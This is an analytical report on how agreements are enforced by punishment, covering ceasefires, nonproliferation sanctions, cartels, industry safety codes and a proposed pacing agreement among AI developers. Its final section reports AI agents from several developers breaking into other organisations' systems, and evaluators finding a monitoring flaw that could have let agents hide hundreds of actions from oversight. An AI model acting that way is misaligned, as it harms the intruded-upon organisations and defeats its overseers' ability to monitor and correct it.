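A guarantee is the closest thing on this list to a standing threat. The other measures mainly help each side learn what the other is doing. An army that must cross an empty zone can't easily launch a surprise attack, and a joint commission can establish that a frightened sentry fired the shots. These measures make violations more likely to be detected or false alarms less common, so a smaller punishment is enough to deter violations.

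Fortna's result could be an illusion if governments had saved their strong agreements for easy cases. In her later book, *Peace Time*, Fortna argues that they usually do the reverse and put more effort into building peace where it is hardest to keep. If so, a simple count would understate the benefit of strong agreements. But statistical controls can only account for what researchers can measure, and nobody has a good measure of how much two governments privately wanted peace.

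Later research with more wars did not confirm her finding. Lo, Hashimoto and Reiter (2008), in *Ensuring Peace*, extended her data to ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and found that the strength of an agreement had "almost no impact" on how long peace lasted. Peace lasted longer when the winner had replaced the loser's government. This effect faded over time if the winner installed a puppet, but not if it installed a democracy. The longer period includes the Second World War, after which the victors occupied Germany and Japan and had little need of ceasefire terms, so the difference may partly reflect which wars each study counted. Even so, Fortna's result is disputed. A victor that can replace the other government also has less need for a poorly verified agreement backed by a standing threat.

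Werner and Yuen (2005), in *Making and Keeping Peace*, argue that penalties and monitoring often matter less than whether the two sides still accept the terms. They found that ceasefires reached under outside pressure were significantly more likely to fail. Ceasefires lasted longer when one side had been winning consistently, because both sides then had similar expectations of another war. If a great power forces an army to halt a day's march from the enemy capital, the army's government will probably believe that it could get more by fighting on, and it may try once the great power loses interest.

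The governments of South Korea and South Vietnam both accepted a ceasefire under heavy American pressure. Thieu's government in South Vietnam fell, while the truce that Rhee opposed in South Korea has lasted for more than seventy years. American troops stayed in Korea and left Vietnam, which suggests that outside pressure does less damage if the outsider remains. The comparison can't settle this, because the military situations also differed. The armies in Korea had been stuck along a fortified line, while North Vietnam kept a large army inside the South.

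Pechenkina (2019), in *Third-Party Pressure for Peace*, collected new data on outside pressure in ceasefires from 1914 to 2001 and separated it by type. Ceasefires under diplomatic pressure tended to break down, while those under military pressure tended to last longer. Economic pressure had no long-run effect. She explains the difference by how much the belligerents would lose in another war. Those that stop fighting because of a diplomatic protest may still dislike the terms, and the protest adds little to what they would lose by fighting again. Military pressure can leave them just as unhappy but gives them more reason to seek changes through negotiation. Because outsiders might have chosen to intervene in particular kinds of war, she also matched similar ceasefires with and without pressure, and got the same results.

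This is the most encouraging of these findings for anyone who wants to back a ceasefire with force, but it concerns pressure to stop a war. A promise to punish breaches years later is different, and Hanoi benefited from that difference. Outsiders that use force to stop a war may also leave troops behind, and those troops could be what keeps the peace.

Research on civil wars gives a clearer result for peacekeepers. Wall and Cortright describe another study by Fortna, which covered 94 ceasefires in 60 civil wars between 1989 and 1999. Peacekeepers reduced the risk of renewed war by 55% to 85%. A 40% risk, for example, would fall to between 6% and 18%. Many peacekeeping forces are too small to defeat either side, so much of their effect probably comes from watching the parties and reassuring them. They can also go where a rival government's inspectors could not, although they usually need the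 parties' consent.

### Threats against nuclear programmes

Deterrence is also hard to study because a threat that works leaves no violation to count. Suppose that 100 governments are thinking about building a nuclear weapon, and the threat of sanctions persuades 80 of them not to start. The 20 that go ahead are the most determined, and sanctions stop only two of them. A researcher who studies only the 20 cases of imposed sanctions will report a success rate of 10%, although the threat prevented 80 other programmes.

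Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that laws Congress passed in the late 1970s made American sanctions against nuclear programmes a credible threat. He finds that sanctions have since deterred governments from starting new programmes but have failed to stop those already under way. A Brown University profile, *Nicholas Miller*, reports that nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980 and only a couple have done so since, so the rate fell from roughly one new programme every two years to one every fifteen years or more.

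A fall like that could have other causes. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970, and many of the countries that could most easily have built a bomb were American allies who already felt protected. Miller therefore compared countries by how much they depended on the United States, since those with more to lose should have been easier to deter. He found that the more dependent countries were much more likely to abstain. South Korea and Taiwan did not go on to build a bomb, though they had already started work on one and faced serious threats from their neighbours. The comparison supports his argument but does not settle it, because countries that depend on American aid often depend on American protection too. They might give up a bomb to keep that protection, whatever Congress threatened to do about aid.

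Reviewers of Miller's later book on the same policy mostly accepted the argument. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, Julia MacDonald called his emphasis on sanctions from the mid-1970s convincing. The policy is a good example of a standing threat that a state can carry out with little harm to itself. But the United States did not always carry out the threat. It cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment programme, then resumed it on a large scale after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan and Pakistan became useful against them. Admiral Fechteler had feared something similar over Korea.

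Threats to bomb nuclear facilities raise a different problem. In *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010) collected every case they could find from 1941 to 2000 in which a government attacked another country's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. The cases include wartime ones as well as peacetime strikes like Israel's destruction of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981. Attacks are rare. In *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*, Fuhrmann counts more than a dozen times since 1941 when a government targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons.

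Fuhrmann and Kreps found little sign that fear of retaliation or international condemnation deterred attackers. Governments were more likely to attack, or consider attacking, if they had recently fought the other country, if its government was highly autocratic, or if the two had very different foreign policy interests. The result for past conflict was strong, with an estimate nearly three times its standard error. FORRT, a group that records replications, reports that Fox and colleagues reran the original data and code in 2020 and got the same figure. This rules out a calculation error but does not test whether the pattern holds in new data, and the original data end long before the strikes on Iran.

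These findings make the threat of a strike easier to believe, at least between bitter enemies. They do much less to assure a country that it will be safe if it complies. A government can stop enriching uranium, but it can't undo a past war, and an autocrat will not give up power to avoid an air strike. If past wars and autocracy are what lead an enemy to consider bombing, a country that complies may remain in nearly as much danger as before. The study does not show how target countries responded to threats, so it can't be used to estimate how many programmes the fear of bombing prevented.

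### Certainty and severity in crime research

Criminologists have far more data on punishment than political scientists do, because crimes are common and governments often change their policing and sentencing laws. Daniel Nagin (2013) reviewed this research in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* and concluded that a higher chance of being caught deters crime more effectively than a harsher sentence. He found little evidence that lengthening already long prison sentences deters many people. Putting more police on the street, or sending existing police to the places with the most crime, can have a substantial effect on deterrence.

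One of Nagin's examples is occupied Denmark, where German troops arrested the police force in September 1944. Robberies rose sharply, although the legal penalty had not changed. Fraud rose less, perhaps because police patrols had never done much to prevent it. Nagin also distinguishes between police who catch offenders after a crime and police who prevent one by standing nearby. The American troops in Korea are somewhat like an officer standing outside a bank, because an attacker would meet them before any debate about punishment began.

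In the deterrence condition, (p − a)D ≥ G, doubling the punishment has the same effect as doubling the gap between the detection probability and the false alarm rate. There are good reasons to doubt that governments behave like the offenders in Nagin's review. If they did, better inspection would deter them more than the formula implies, and threatening a bigger war would deter them less. But many offenders act on impulse, and someone facing a thirty-year sentence may barely think about the last ten years. A government deciding whether to hide a weapons programme usually has months to consider the risk, and bombing would come sooner than the last years of a long prison sentence.

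Even within criminology, some promising results did not last. A probation programme in Hawaii punished every failed drug test with a short, nearly certain jail stay, and its early trial reported large falls in drug use and new arrests. When researchers tried the approach at four sites on the American mainland, it did not reduce new arrests overall. Enforcing a ceasefire may also require a government to fight a war, whereas a police officer loses very little by making an arrest.

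## Agreements among companies: cartels and industry safety codes

Companies also make agreements that their partners are tempted to break. They can't go to war over a breach, but they can punish it in several other ways.

| Punishment | What the cheat loses | Main difficulty for the other members |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting prices | Profits, until prices recover | Innocent members lose profits too |
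| Expulsion | The benefits of membership | The expelled company no longer has to follow the rules |
| Refusing to deal | Supplies, customers or shared services | Members lose business, and competition law often forbids it |
| Publishing the breach | Its reputation with customers, investors and neighbours | The scandal may damage the whole industry |
| Suing | Damages, or the freedom to continue | The contract must be lawful and the evidence good enough for a court |
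| Reporting it to a regulator | Fines, or permission to operate | The regulator must have power over the conduct and be willing to use it |

Cartels usually punish violations with price wars, because a company can start one without proving anything to anyone. Expulsion from a trade association is a fairly weak punishment because, as Nash points out in a survey of industry environmental codes, a company can enjoy many of the association's benefits, such as its lobbying, without being a member.

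Some cartels have used a punishment that compensates the victims. In the early 1990s the main producers of citric acid ran a secret cartel and had Swiss auditors check the sales that each member reported. A company that sold more than its quota one year had to buy citric acid the next year from members that had sold less than theirs. In November 1991 the members decided that one producer, Haarmann and Reimer, should buy 7,000 tons from another, ADM, and it apparently did. This kind of punishment passes Farrell and Maskin's test because the victims gain by carrying it out and have no reason to call it off. The members' production stayed very close to the plan. But the auditors had made cheating easy to see, and the railroads of the 1880s had no such auditors.

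### The railroad cartel

The Joint Executive Committee was a group of railroads that carried grain from Chicago to the East Coast. Ellison (2022) explains in an MIT lecture that the railroads wanted a cartel because laying track was very expensive but carrying one more load of grain was cheap, so competition could push prices too low for them to recover their investment. The committee set an official rate and allotted each member a share of the traffic. It operated openly because such cartels were legal in the United States until 1887.

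The railroads hired a consultant, Albert Fink, to run the arrangement. His employees counted the cars leaving Chicago, so he knew how much grain each railroad carried, but nobody could see what a shipper had paid. If the official rate was 30 cents per hundred pounds, a railroad that secretly charged 25 and thereby doubled its load would raise its revenue by two thirds. The other railroads would notice only that they were carrying less than their share, which could also happen because a large shipper had chosen another line that week. Total traffic also varied from under 5,000 tons a week to more than 76,000, partly because ships on the Great Lakes took some of the grain whenever the lakes were free of ice.

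The railroads had repeated price wars, which earlier writers had taken as signs that the cartel was failing. Porter (1983), in *A Study of Cartel Stability*, asked whether they were instead the punishments that Green and Porter's theory predicts. He had weekly figures for the 328 weeks from January 1880 to April 1886, and had to separate the effect of cooperation from ordinary changes in the grain trade. He assumed that the opening of the lakes to shipping changed demand for rail transport but not the prices the railroads set at a given level of traffic, and that cooperation changed those prices but not demand.

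Porter first classified the weeks using trade-press reports of price wars. He then set those reports aside and used a statistical procedure to sort the weeks into two groups with different pricing. A model with two kinds of pricing fitted the data much better than a model with one. In the weeks that the procedure classed as cooperative, prices were about two thirds higher than they would otherwise have been, and traffic was about a third lower. The table gives the number of cooperative weeks under each method, from Mariuzzo and Walsh (2013), *Commodity Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880–1886*.

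| Year | Weeks covered | Cooperative weeks, from press reports | Cooperative weeks, from Porter's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1880 | 52 | 52 | 52 |
| 1881 | 52 | 15 | 26 |
| 1882 | 52 | 48 | 41 |
| 1883 | 52 | 47 | 52 |
| 1884 | 52 | 22 | 33 |
| 1885 | 52 | 12 | 26 |
| 1886 | 16 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 328 | 203 | 246 |

The railroads therefore spent between a quarter and nearly two fifths of the period in price wars. The two methods often give different dates for these wars, so any explanation of what started them depends on uncertain dates.

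Porter had shown that pricing switched back and forth, but not what set off each switch. Ellison (1994) compared two theories of the cause. In Green and Porter's, a war starts when the members see a bad signal. In Rotemberg and Saloner's, a cartel is under most strain when demand is high and about to fall, because a cheat can gain a lot immediately and has less future profit to lose. Ellison found some support for the first theory. According to Mariuzzo and Walsh, he also tested four signals that might have made the railroads suspect one another, such as one railroad's unusually large market share. He found little evidence that any of the four started a war, but some evidence that random changes in demand did.

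Mariuzzo and Walsh reached a similar result with new data. They used the prices of grain for immediate and later delivery to measure what traders had expected, and found that price wars followed surprises in the New York grain market. Unlike Ellison, they estimated that predictable changes in demand affected how far the railroads could raise prices above cost. Lobato and Walsh, in *Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee, 1880-1886*, had also argued that the railroads could not sustain the most profitable price in winter because they knew that lake shipping would soon resume and take away business.

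If Ellison is right, the railroads mostly punished one another for bad luck in the grain market. That fits Green and Porter's theory, in which price wars happen even though nobody cheats, but it would also fit a weak cartel that broke down whenever business disappointed its members. *The JEC Revisited* offers another reason for weakness. The railroads were deep in debt, and a company that may not survive the year has less to lose by cheating because it cares less about later profits. The cartel of express companies in the same period, whose members were all creditors, never broke down. However, these are only two cartels, and they differed in more than debt.

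Evidence from other industries on whether price wars help cartels is also mixed. In *Do Price Wars Facilitate Collusion?*, Levenstein studied the records of the American bromine cartel from 1885 to 1914. She found that the members' information and their ability to design punishments affected whether they succeeded, but she doubted that price wars helped much. Still, Levenstein and Suslow (2006) reviewed many studies in *What Determines Cartel Success?* and concluded that many cartels survive.

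### Talking before punishing

American sugar refiners tried to make cheating easier to see through the Sugar Institute, which they founded in the late 1920s. Genesove and Mullin report in *The Sugar Institute Learns to Organize Information Exchange* that it enforced a code of ethics meant to make price cuts more transparent. The institute never fixed prices, output or market shares. A refiner could still lower its price, but had to announce the cut openly and offer it to everyone. Its rivals could then match the cut at once, so the refiner had little to gain from making it.

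In 2001 the two economists published a study of notes from the institute's weekly meetings. When refiners suspected a rival of giving a secret discount, they usually investigated before acting, and the accused company had a chance to explain. They also used the meetings to clarify ambiguous rules and to tell one another about unusual sales in advance, so that nobody would mistake those sales for cheating. The open prices raised the detection probability, and the meetings lowered the false alarm rate.

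Some refiners cheated anyway, which should not happen in Green and Porter's model. The others retaliated only in limited ways and did not abandon the whole arrangement, partly because their contracts with selling agents made a quick response difficult. Theory predicts harsher punishment. But a small punishment can be enough when cheats are likely to be caught and honest companies are unlikely to be wrongly accused, so the refiners' restraint may have been sensible. The punishment may also have been too mild, since the cheating continued. The meetings that prevented misunderstandings had also helped the refiners keep sugar expensive, and the Supreme Court ruled against the institute in 1936.

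### Responsible Care

Sugar refiners could see the benefit of their agreement in their own profits, whereas companies that follow an industry safety code spend money mainly to protect a shared reputation. Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe. The American chemical industry was one of these. In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%.

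The Chemical Manufacturers Association adopted Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. Its six codes listed more than a hundred management practices. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that the codes prescribed practices without setting performance targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much, and might have complied by using less office paper. Each company assessed its own progress once a year, and no outsider had to check the result. The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but by the time of the study it had never done so. A board member called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law was part of the reason for this leniency, because it often limits how companies may penalise one another.

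A programme like this has two weaknesses. The companies with the most to hide are the keenest to join, and members make less effort once they have joined. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls these adverse selection and moral hazard. Supporters of voluntary codes answered that shared technical advice, new values and embarrassment in front of other executives could improve conduct without formal penalties.

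King and Lenox tested these views with emissions reports that federal law requires from factories. Their data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the companies belonged to the programme in 1990, and 160 in 1996, but they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, so a pound of arsenic counted far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

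The companies that joined were dirtier than others of their size in the same business. They were also larger, more concentrated in chemicals and better known. King and Lenox measured how well known a company was by asking business students whether they recognised its name. Members then improved more slowly than non-members, relative to their part of the industry. The difference was small, about a ninth of the typical variation in yearly improvement, but statistically significant. It stopped being significant when King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. That test depends on the few companies that joined or left between 1990 and 1996, so it had little chance of finding an effect.

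The researchers also compared the years before and after the programme began. After 1990, non-members cut their total emissions faster than before, by about 11 percentage points a year, while members sped up by less than 2 points. The gap remained significant after the researchers allowed for fixed differences between companies, although they had only three years of data from before the programme. They suggest that Responsible Care may have had more effect on non-members than on members, perhaps by drawing public attention to them.

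These results give good reason to doubt that the programme made its members cleaner, but less reason to think it made them dirtier, because members may have reported their emissions more carefully. The study also did not measure accidents, which had alarmed the public. Total emissions across the industry fell by nearly half over the decade, so members could have improved a good deal and still lagged behind non-members. King and Lenox plausibly blame the lack of sanctions, but they had no version of Responsible Care with sanctions for comparison.

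The industry later changed the programme. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), an industry representative responded to Lenox's research by saying that a modernised management system had replaced the old codes, and that members now had to follow a security programme with "third-party verification". According to a federal report that King cites in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, his research with Lenox played a direct role in improving the programme. Outside checks fixed one of its obvious defects, which was that a company could simply grade itself. But an auditor can confirm that a company has a management system without showing that it pollutes less, and King and Lenox's data end before the change.

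### The nuclear operators and their regulator

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The companies that ran American nuclear plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* describes how INPO changed those companies, based on more than a hundred interviews. The title refers to the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could ruin them all. The chemical companies had a similar fear after Bhopal, but the nuclear companies built a much stricter system.

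INPO sent teams to inspect each nuclear plant, including experienced staff from other companies who could recognize a badly run control room. It graded the plants and showed chief executives how theirs compared with the rest. The industry's insurer took the grades into account when it set premiums, so a poor grade could be expensive even if nothing had gone wrong. Unlike a price war, this punishment was automatic and didn't require anyone else to lose money.

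The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that could close a plant, backed up INPO. Rees called it the "regulatory gorilla in the closet", according to King and Lenox. They report that INPO twice chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of these cases. So few reports are consistent with an effective threat, which would seldom need to be carried out. The threat also let INPO keep most of its findings private, which probably made plant staff more willing to talk to its inspectors.

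Nuclear companies may have had less to fear from the NRC than this suggests. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), a report by POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, quotes an NRC official who complained in 1987 that the agency had "essentially left it to the nuclear industry to regulate itself". If he was right, INPO's success owed more to insurance, embarrassment and fear of another accident than to the NRC.

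It is also hard to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company that ran a nuclear plant belonged to it, so Rees could not compare members with non-members, as King and Lenox had done, and the accident had changed government rules at the same time. The nuclear companies had other advantages. There were few of them, and regulation limited competition between them, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactor better. King and Lenox conclude that industry codes may need penalties administered by "informed outsiders", who know enough to judge a company but do not compete with it.

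### When the agreement restrains research

Companies might also agree to avoid or slow a line of research. A breach may not change any price, pollute a river or cause an accident, so outsiders may learn of it only when the company announces a product. Even then, the product may look the same as one that came from permitted work.

The railroads' punishment would work badly here. A railroad that cut its rates gained traffic only until the others matched the cut, whereas a company that has done forbidden research keeps what it learned. If the other companies respond by resuming their own research, they start behind. Iklé raised the same problem about the test ban, and a longer suspension of the agreement would not solve it. The others would need to take away the benefit of the research, for example by making the cheat share its results or delay its product. A contract could provide for either,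 if the contract was lawful and a court or arbitrator could establish what the company had done.

The problem of false alarms would carry over more easily. A company can overtake its rivals because it cheated or because one of its scientists had a good idea. Rivals who treated every surprising success as a breach would punish good scientists along with cheats, much as the railroads fought price wars after surprises in the grain market. Asking for an explanation first, as the refiners did, would help, but the refiners could check a disputed sale against invoices and with customers. A research company can explain its success in detail only by revealing its secrets, so it would need to give that explanation to someone other than its competitors.

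Fink's car counters could not see the discounts, so they counted the cars that a railroad needed in order to profit from discounting. An inspector of research could similarly count equipment, materials or staff. This works well if the forbidden research needs far more of them than permitted research does. If it needs the same laboratory and the same ten people, the inspector would have to know what those people were working on.

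Self-assessment looks even less promising for research than it was for chemicals. King and Lenox could detect Responsible Care's weakness only because the law made factories report their emissions, and they warn that a similar study would be almost impossible in many industries. Without such reports, a code that restrained research could attract companies that wanted a good reputation but didn't intend to change their behavior, and nobody would have the data to expose them.

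INPO's combination of expert inspectors and a regulator is the most useful model, because it doesn't depend on rivals being willing to hurt themselves to punish a violator. But the NRC already had the authority to shut down any reactor, and a nuclear plant is too large to hide. A regulator could do the same for research only if the law let it enter the laboratory and stop the work. Insurance would probably help less. An insurer can charge more for a badly run reactor because it would have to pay for the damage, but secret research may cause no insured damage until long after the company has gained its lead.

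## AI developers: who could punish a breach, and whether it would be enough

By early December 2026, the heads of several companies that train the most capable AI models (*developers*) had said that their industry should slow down. None had announced a *pacing agreement*, in which developers would limit how fast they make their models more capable. To back such an agreement with a threat of punishment, developers would need someone able to carry it out. They would also need legal advice, because they might face punishment under American law just for making the agreement.

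### What the developers had promised

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind. It rewrote that policy in February 2026, and Semafor reported that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is understandable, since a company that pauses alone mostly just loses customers to its rivals. But because Anthropic had made the promise unilaterally, it could withdraw it without anyone else's agreement.

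In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the rest of the industry to slow down too, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that work on preventing risks needed time to keep up. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, his two main reasons were that AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and that in July a large group of OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

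Dario Amodei wanted independent evaluators to work inside each developer, with access like an employee's. Developers in democratic countries would also agree on safety standards and limits, and democratic governments would seek terms with authoritarian ones where they could. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, the limits might include caps on training compute and on the use of AI to improve AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI also promised to admit evaluators, and Elon Musk of xAI wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither endorsed the whole plan. Alaga and Schuett's *Coordinated pausing* had earlier proposed a joint slowdown, in which all developers would pause related work when one developer's model fails a test for dangerous capabilities.

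On 29 September President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House accord. It calls on each company to control the risks of its models, have an internal team check the controls, bring in an outside auditor, and put a committee of independent directors in charge of the results. Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review notes that the accord sets no penalties, names no agency to supervise it, does not define an independent auditor and does not require anyone to publish the audits. It also does not limit how fast any company develops AI. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

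The biggest change after that came on 30 November. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that Anthropic had put off the first stage of training its next model until at least January. The company also said it would wait fourteen days after it finishes training a new leading model before using that model in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published the same day, proposed principles for a law. According to InfoQ's *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), one is a compulsory waiting period of the same kind, initially 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. OpenAI published its own proposals within hours.

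Anthropic's delay was only partial, because smaller research projects continued, as UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports. It was also a promise Anthropic made only about its own conduct, so starting training in December would have embarrassed the company but broken no agreement with a rival.

### Who could punish a breach

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers, so it could pursue a developer that advertised a waiting period under a pacing agreement and secretly ignored it. The FTC would have to show that the promise mattered to customers. For a first offence it can usually do little more than order the company to stop, and fines follow only if the company disobeys. The FTC could not punish a developer for dropping the promise openly. By early October it had opened an industry-wide investigation of AI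 developers, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Shareholders may be a bigger worry for Anthropic, which listed its shares on 19 November, because investors can sue a listed company over false statements that affected its share price.

Some states have laws specifically for AI developers. Tam explains in *United States* that California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028. Several bills in Congress would go further and allow the suspension of dangerous systems, but none had become law by late November. California's law is the most useful for pacing because it also penalises large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks. If a developer wrote a waiting period into its framework,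 the state's attorney general could enforce it. However, the fine is at most $1 million per violation, and the developer can later amend the framework.

The European Commission can impose larger fines. Under the EU's AI Act, it can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is more. It can also order the provider to withdraw a model from the European market. But these powers enforce only the duties in the act, such as documenting models, assessing serious risks and reporting incidents, so a developer that met those duties could not be fined under the act for breaking a pacing agreement.

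The injured developers could sue for breach of contract. A lawsuit would help with detection, since a court can make the accused company hand over internal records. But courts will not enforce a contract that violates competition law. They also generally refuse to enforce agreed damages far above any plausible loss, so the developers could not set a penalty of $50 billion in the contract. And it would be hard to prove how much they had lost because a rival did its research too fast.

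A company that supplies chips or cloud computing could cut off a developer that broke the agreement, and a cloud supplier could do it almost immediately. But chips the developer already owned would keep working. Suppliers would also be punishing some of their best customers, and some would hurt themselves because they own part of the developer. *The “Safety” Cartel*, from the newsletter aicentral, puts Microsoft's share of OpenAI at roughly 27% and reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic added $16.8 billion to its earnings in one quarter. A supplier with that much to lose would probably want very good evidence before acting.

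The other developers could also go back to full speed. They wouldn't need a court or proof, and each company may lawfully decide on its own to compete. But the developer that cheated would keep its head start, and a return to racing would revive the danger that led them to sign. If the others believed racing was dangerous, they would do better to forgive the breach and slow down again, and a developer considering cheating could count on that.

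### Why developers may not agree on pace, or punish one another

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts condemn some kinds outright, including price-fixing and agreements between competitors to restrict output. For others, they weigh the benefits to competition against the harm. Holland & Knight warn that a court could treat a pacing agreement as a restriction of output and condemn it whatever its purpose. Developers would face less legal risk if they did safety research together and each set its own timetable, but they would then have no agreement on pace.

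A safety motive might not protect AI developers from antitrust liability. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down a professional society's ban on competitive bidding by engineers. The society had argued that price competition would lead to shoddy work and endanger the public, but the Court rejected this as a defence.

Punishing a cheat could itself get developers into trouble under antitrust law. In the 1930s the Fashion Originators' Guild of America tried to stop the copying of dress designs. Its members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and the guild inspected the shops, audited its members' books, fined those who broke the rules and held hearings for the accused. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1941, partly because the guild had set itself up as a private government with its own tribunals. A pacing agreement with inspectors, hearings and penalties would look similar.

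Lawyers disagree about how far such precedents apply to AI. Clubic's *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir* reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and are lawful. John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, thinks the developers have made their legal position harder to defend by talking about slowing down, when they could have proposed joint safety protocols and treated the delay as a side effect.

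Clubic also reports that the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion for agreeing not to clean their exhaust beyond what the law required. A pacing agreement would also limit how quickly rivals improve a product, although it is supposed to make models safer, whereas the carmakers' agreement made cars dirtier. Cartel fines in Europe can reach 10% of turnover, so a developer could face a higher maximum fine for making a pacing agreement than for breaching the AI Act. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit in the United States over alleged coordination among leading developers to slow AI.

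In September Amodei suggested that the government could mediate between the companies or waive antitrust rules. PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* says he requested a narrow waiver for safety measures. But Koenig's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (2026) says AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together.

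The proposal has little support among antitrust officials. In a speech quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said, "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging." Two former officials quoted there, Lina Khan and Jonathan Kanter, argue that existing law is adequate, and Kanter adds that it does not prohibit legitimate work on safety. They are probably right about sharing information on software flaws, but that is little help to developers who want to agree on how fast to proceed. According to the same article, the government's 2014 statement on sharing cybersecurity information, a possible model, does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their speed or release dates.

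Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance. The Justice Department could, for example, review a specific plan and state in a letter whether it intended to challenge it. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. An existing law on joint research offers partial protection, according to Holland & Knight. Congress could avoid most of the difficulty by imposing the same limit on every developer. The companies would then not need to agree among themselves, and a regulator would punish breaches. Amodei's November principles take this approach.

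### What an evaluator could see

A pacing agreement could restrict several activities, some much easier to detect than others. Model releases are public. A cloud supplier or an on-site evaluator would probably notice the first stage of training, because it uses a lot of computing power for a long time. But people outside the company would probably not know if researchers used a finished model to help design its successor during a fourteen-day wait.

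The incidents of 2026 give a rough idea of how slowly bad news can reach people outside the developer. The table's list of incidents comes from KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, and the date of Anthropic's earliest breach comes from Anadolu Agency.

| Developer | What its models did | When | When the developer disclosed it | How it came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
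| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | Mid-July | 21 July | Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and OpenAI later traced it to its own agents |
| Anthropic | Broke into three organisations | From April | 30 July | Anthropic reviewed 141,000 test runs |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | 18 September | The Wall Street Journal made an inquiry |

In each case the models broke into someone else's systems, so there was a victim who might have noticed. The two breaches that no victim is known to have reported did not become public for months. A breach of a pacing agreement would have no such victim, and a developer that cheated on purpose would try to hide it. These incidents may understate the chance of detection, because the developers had not yet let in embedded evaluators when they happened.

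The non-profits METR and Redwood Research tried out the arrangement at OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August, with one researcher each. The researchers saw internal code and documents and had access to some technical staff. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found several weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the system. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses in its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got only a broad summary, which OpenAI had the right to redact.

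METR also studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, which is what a pacing agreement would limit. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers. According to the blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If an agreement had capped Anthropic at 1.5 times the earlier pace, METR could not have told with any confidence whether Anthropic was complying.

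Anthropic redacted much of the report. McCandlish explained that details of what was driving the acceleration were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. This is a reasonable worry, but if Anthropic had been bound by a pacing agreement, the other signatories would have had to take METR's word for its conclusions.

A common measure of capability would make a limit on pace easier to check. InfoQ reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Evaluators at different companies could all report perplexity, though it might miss skills that a model acquires in later stages of training.

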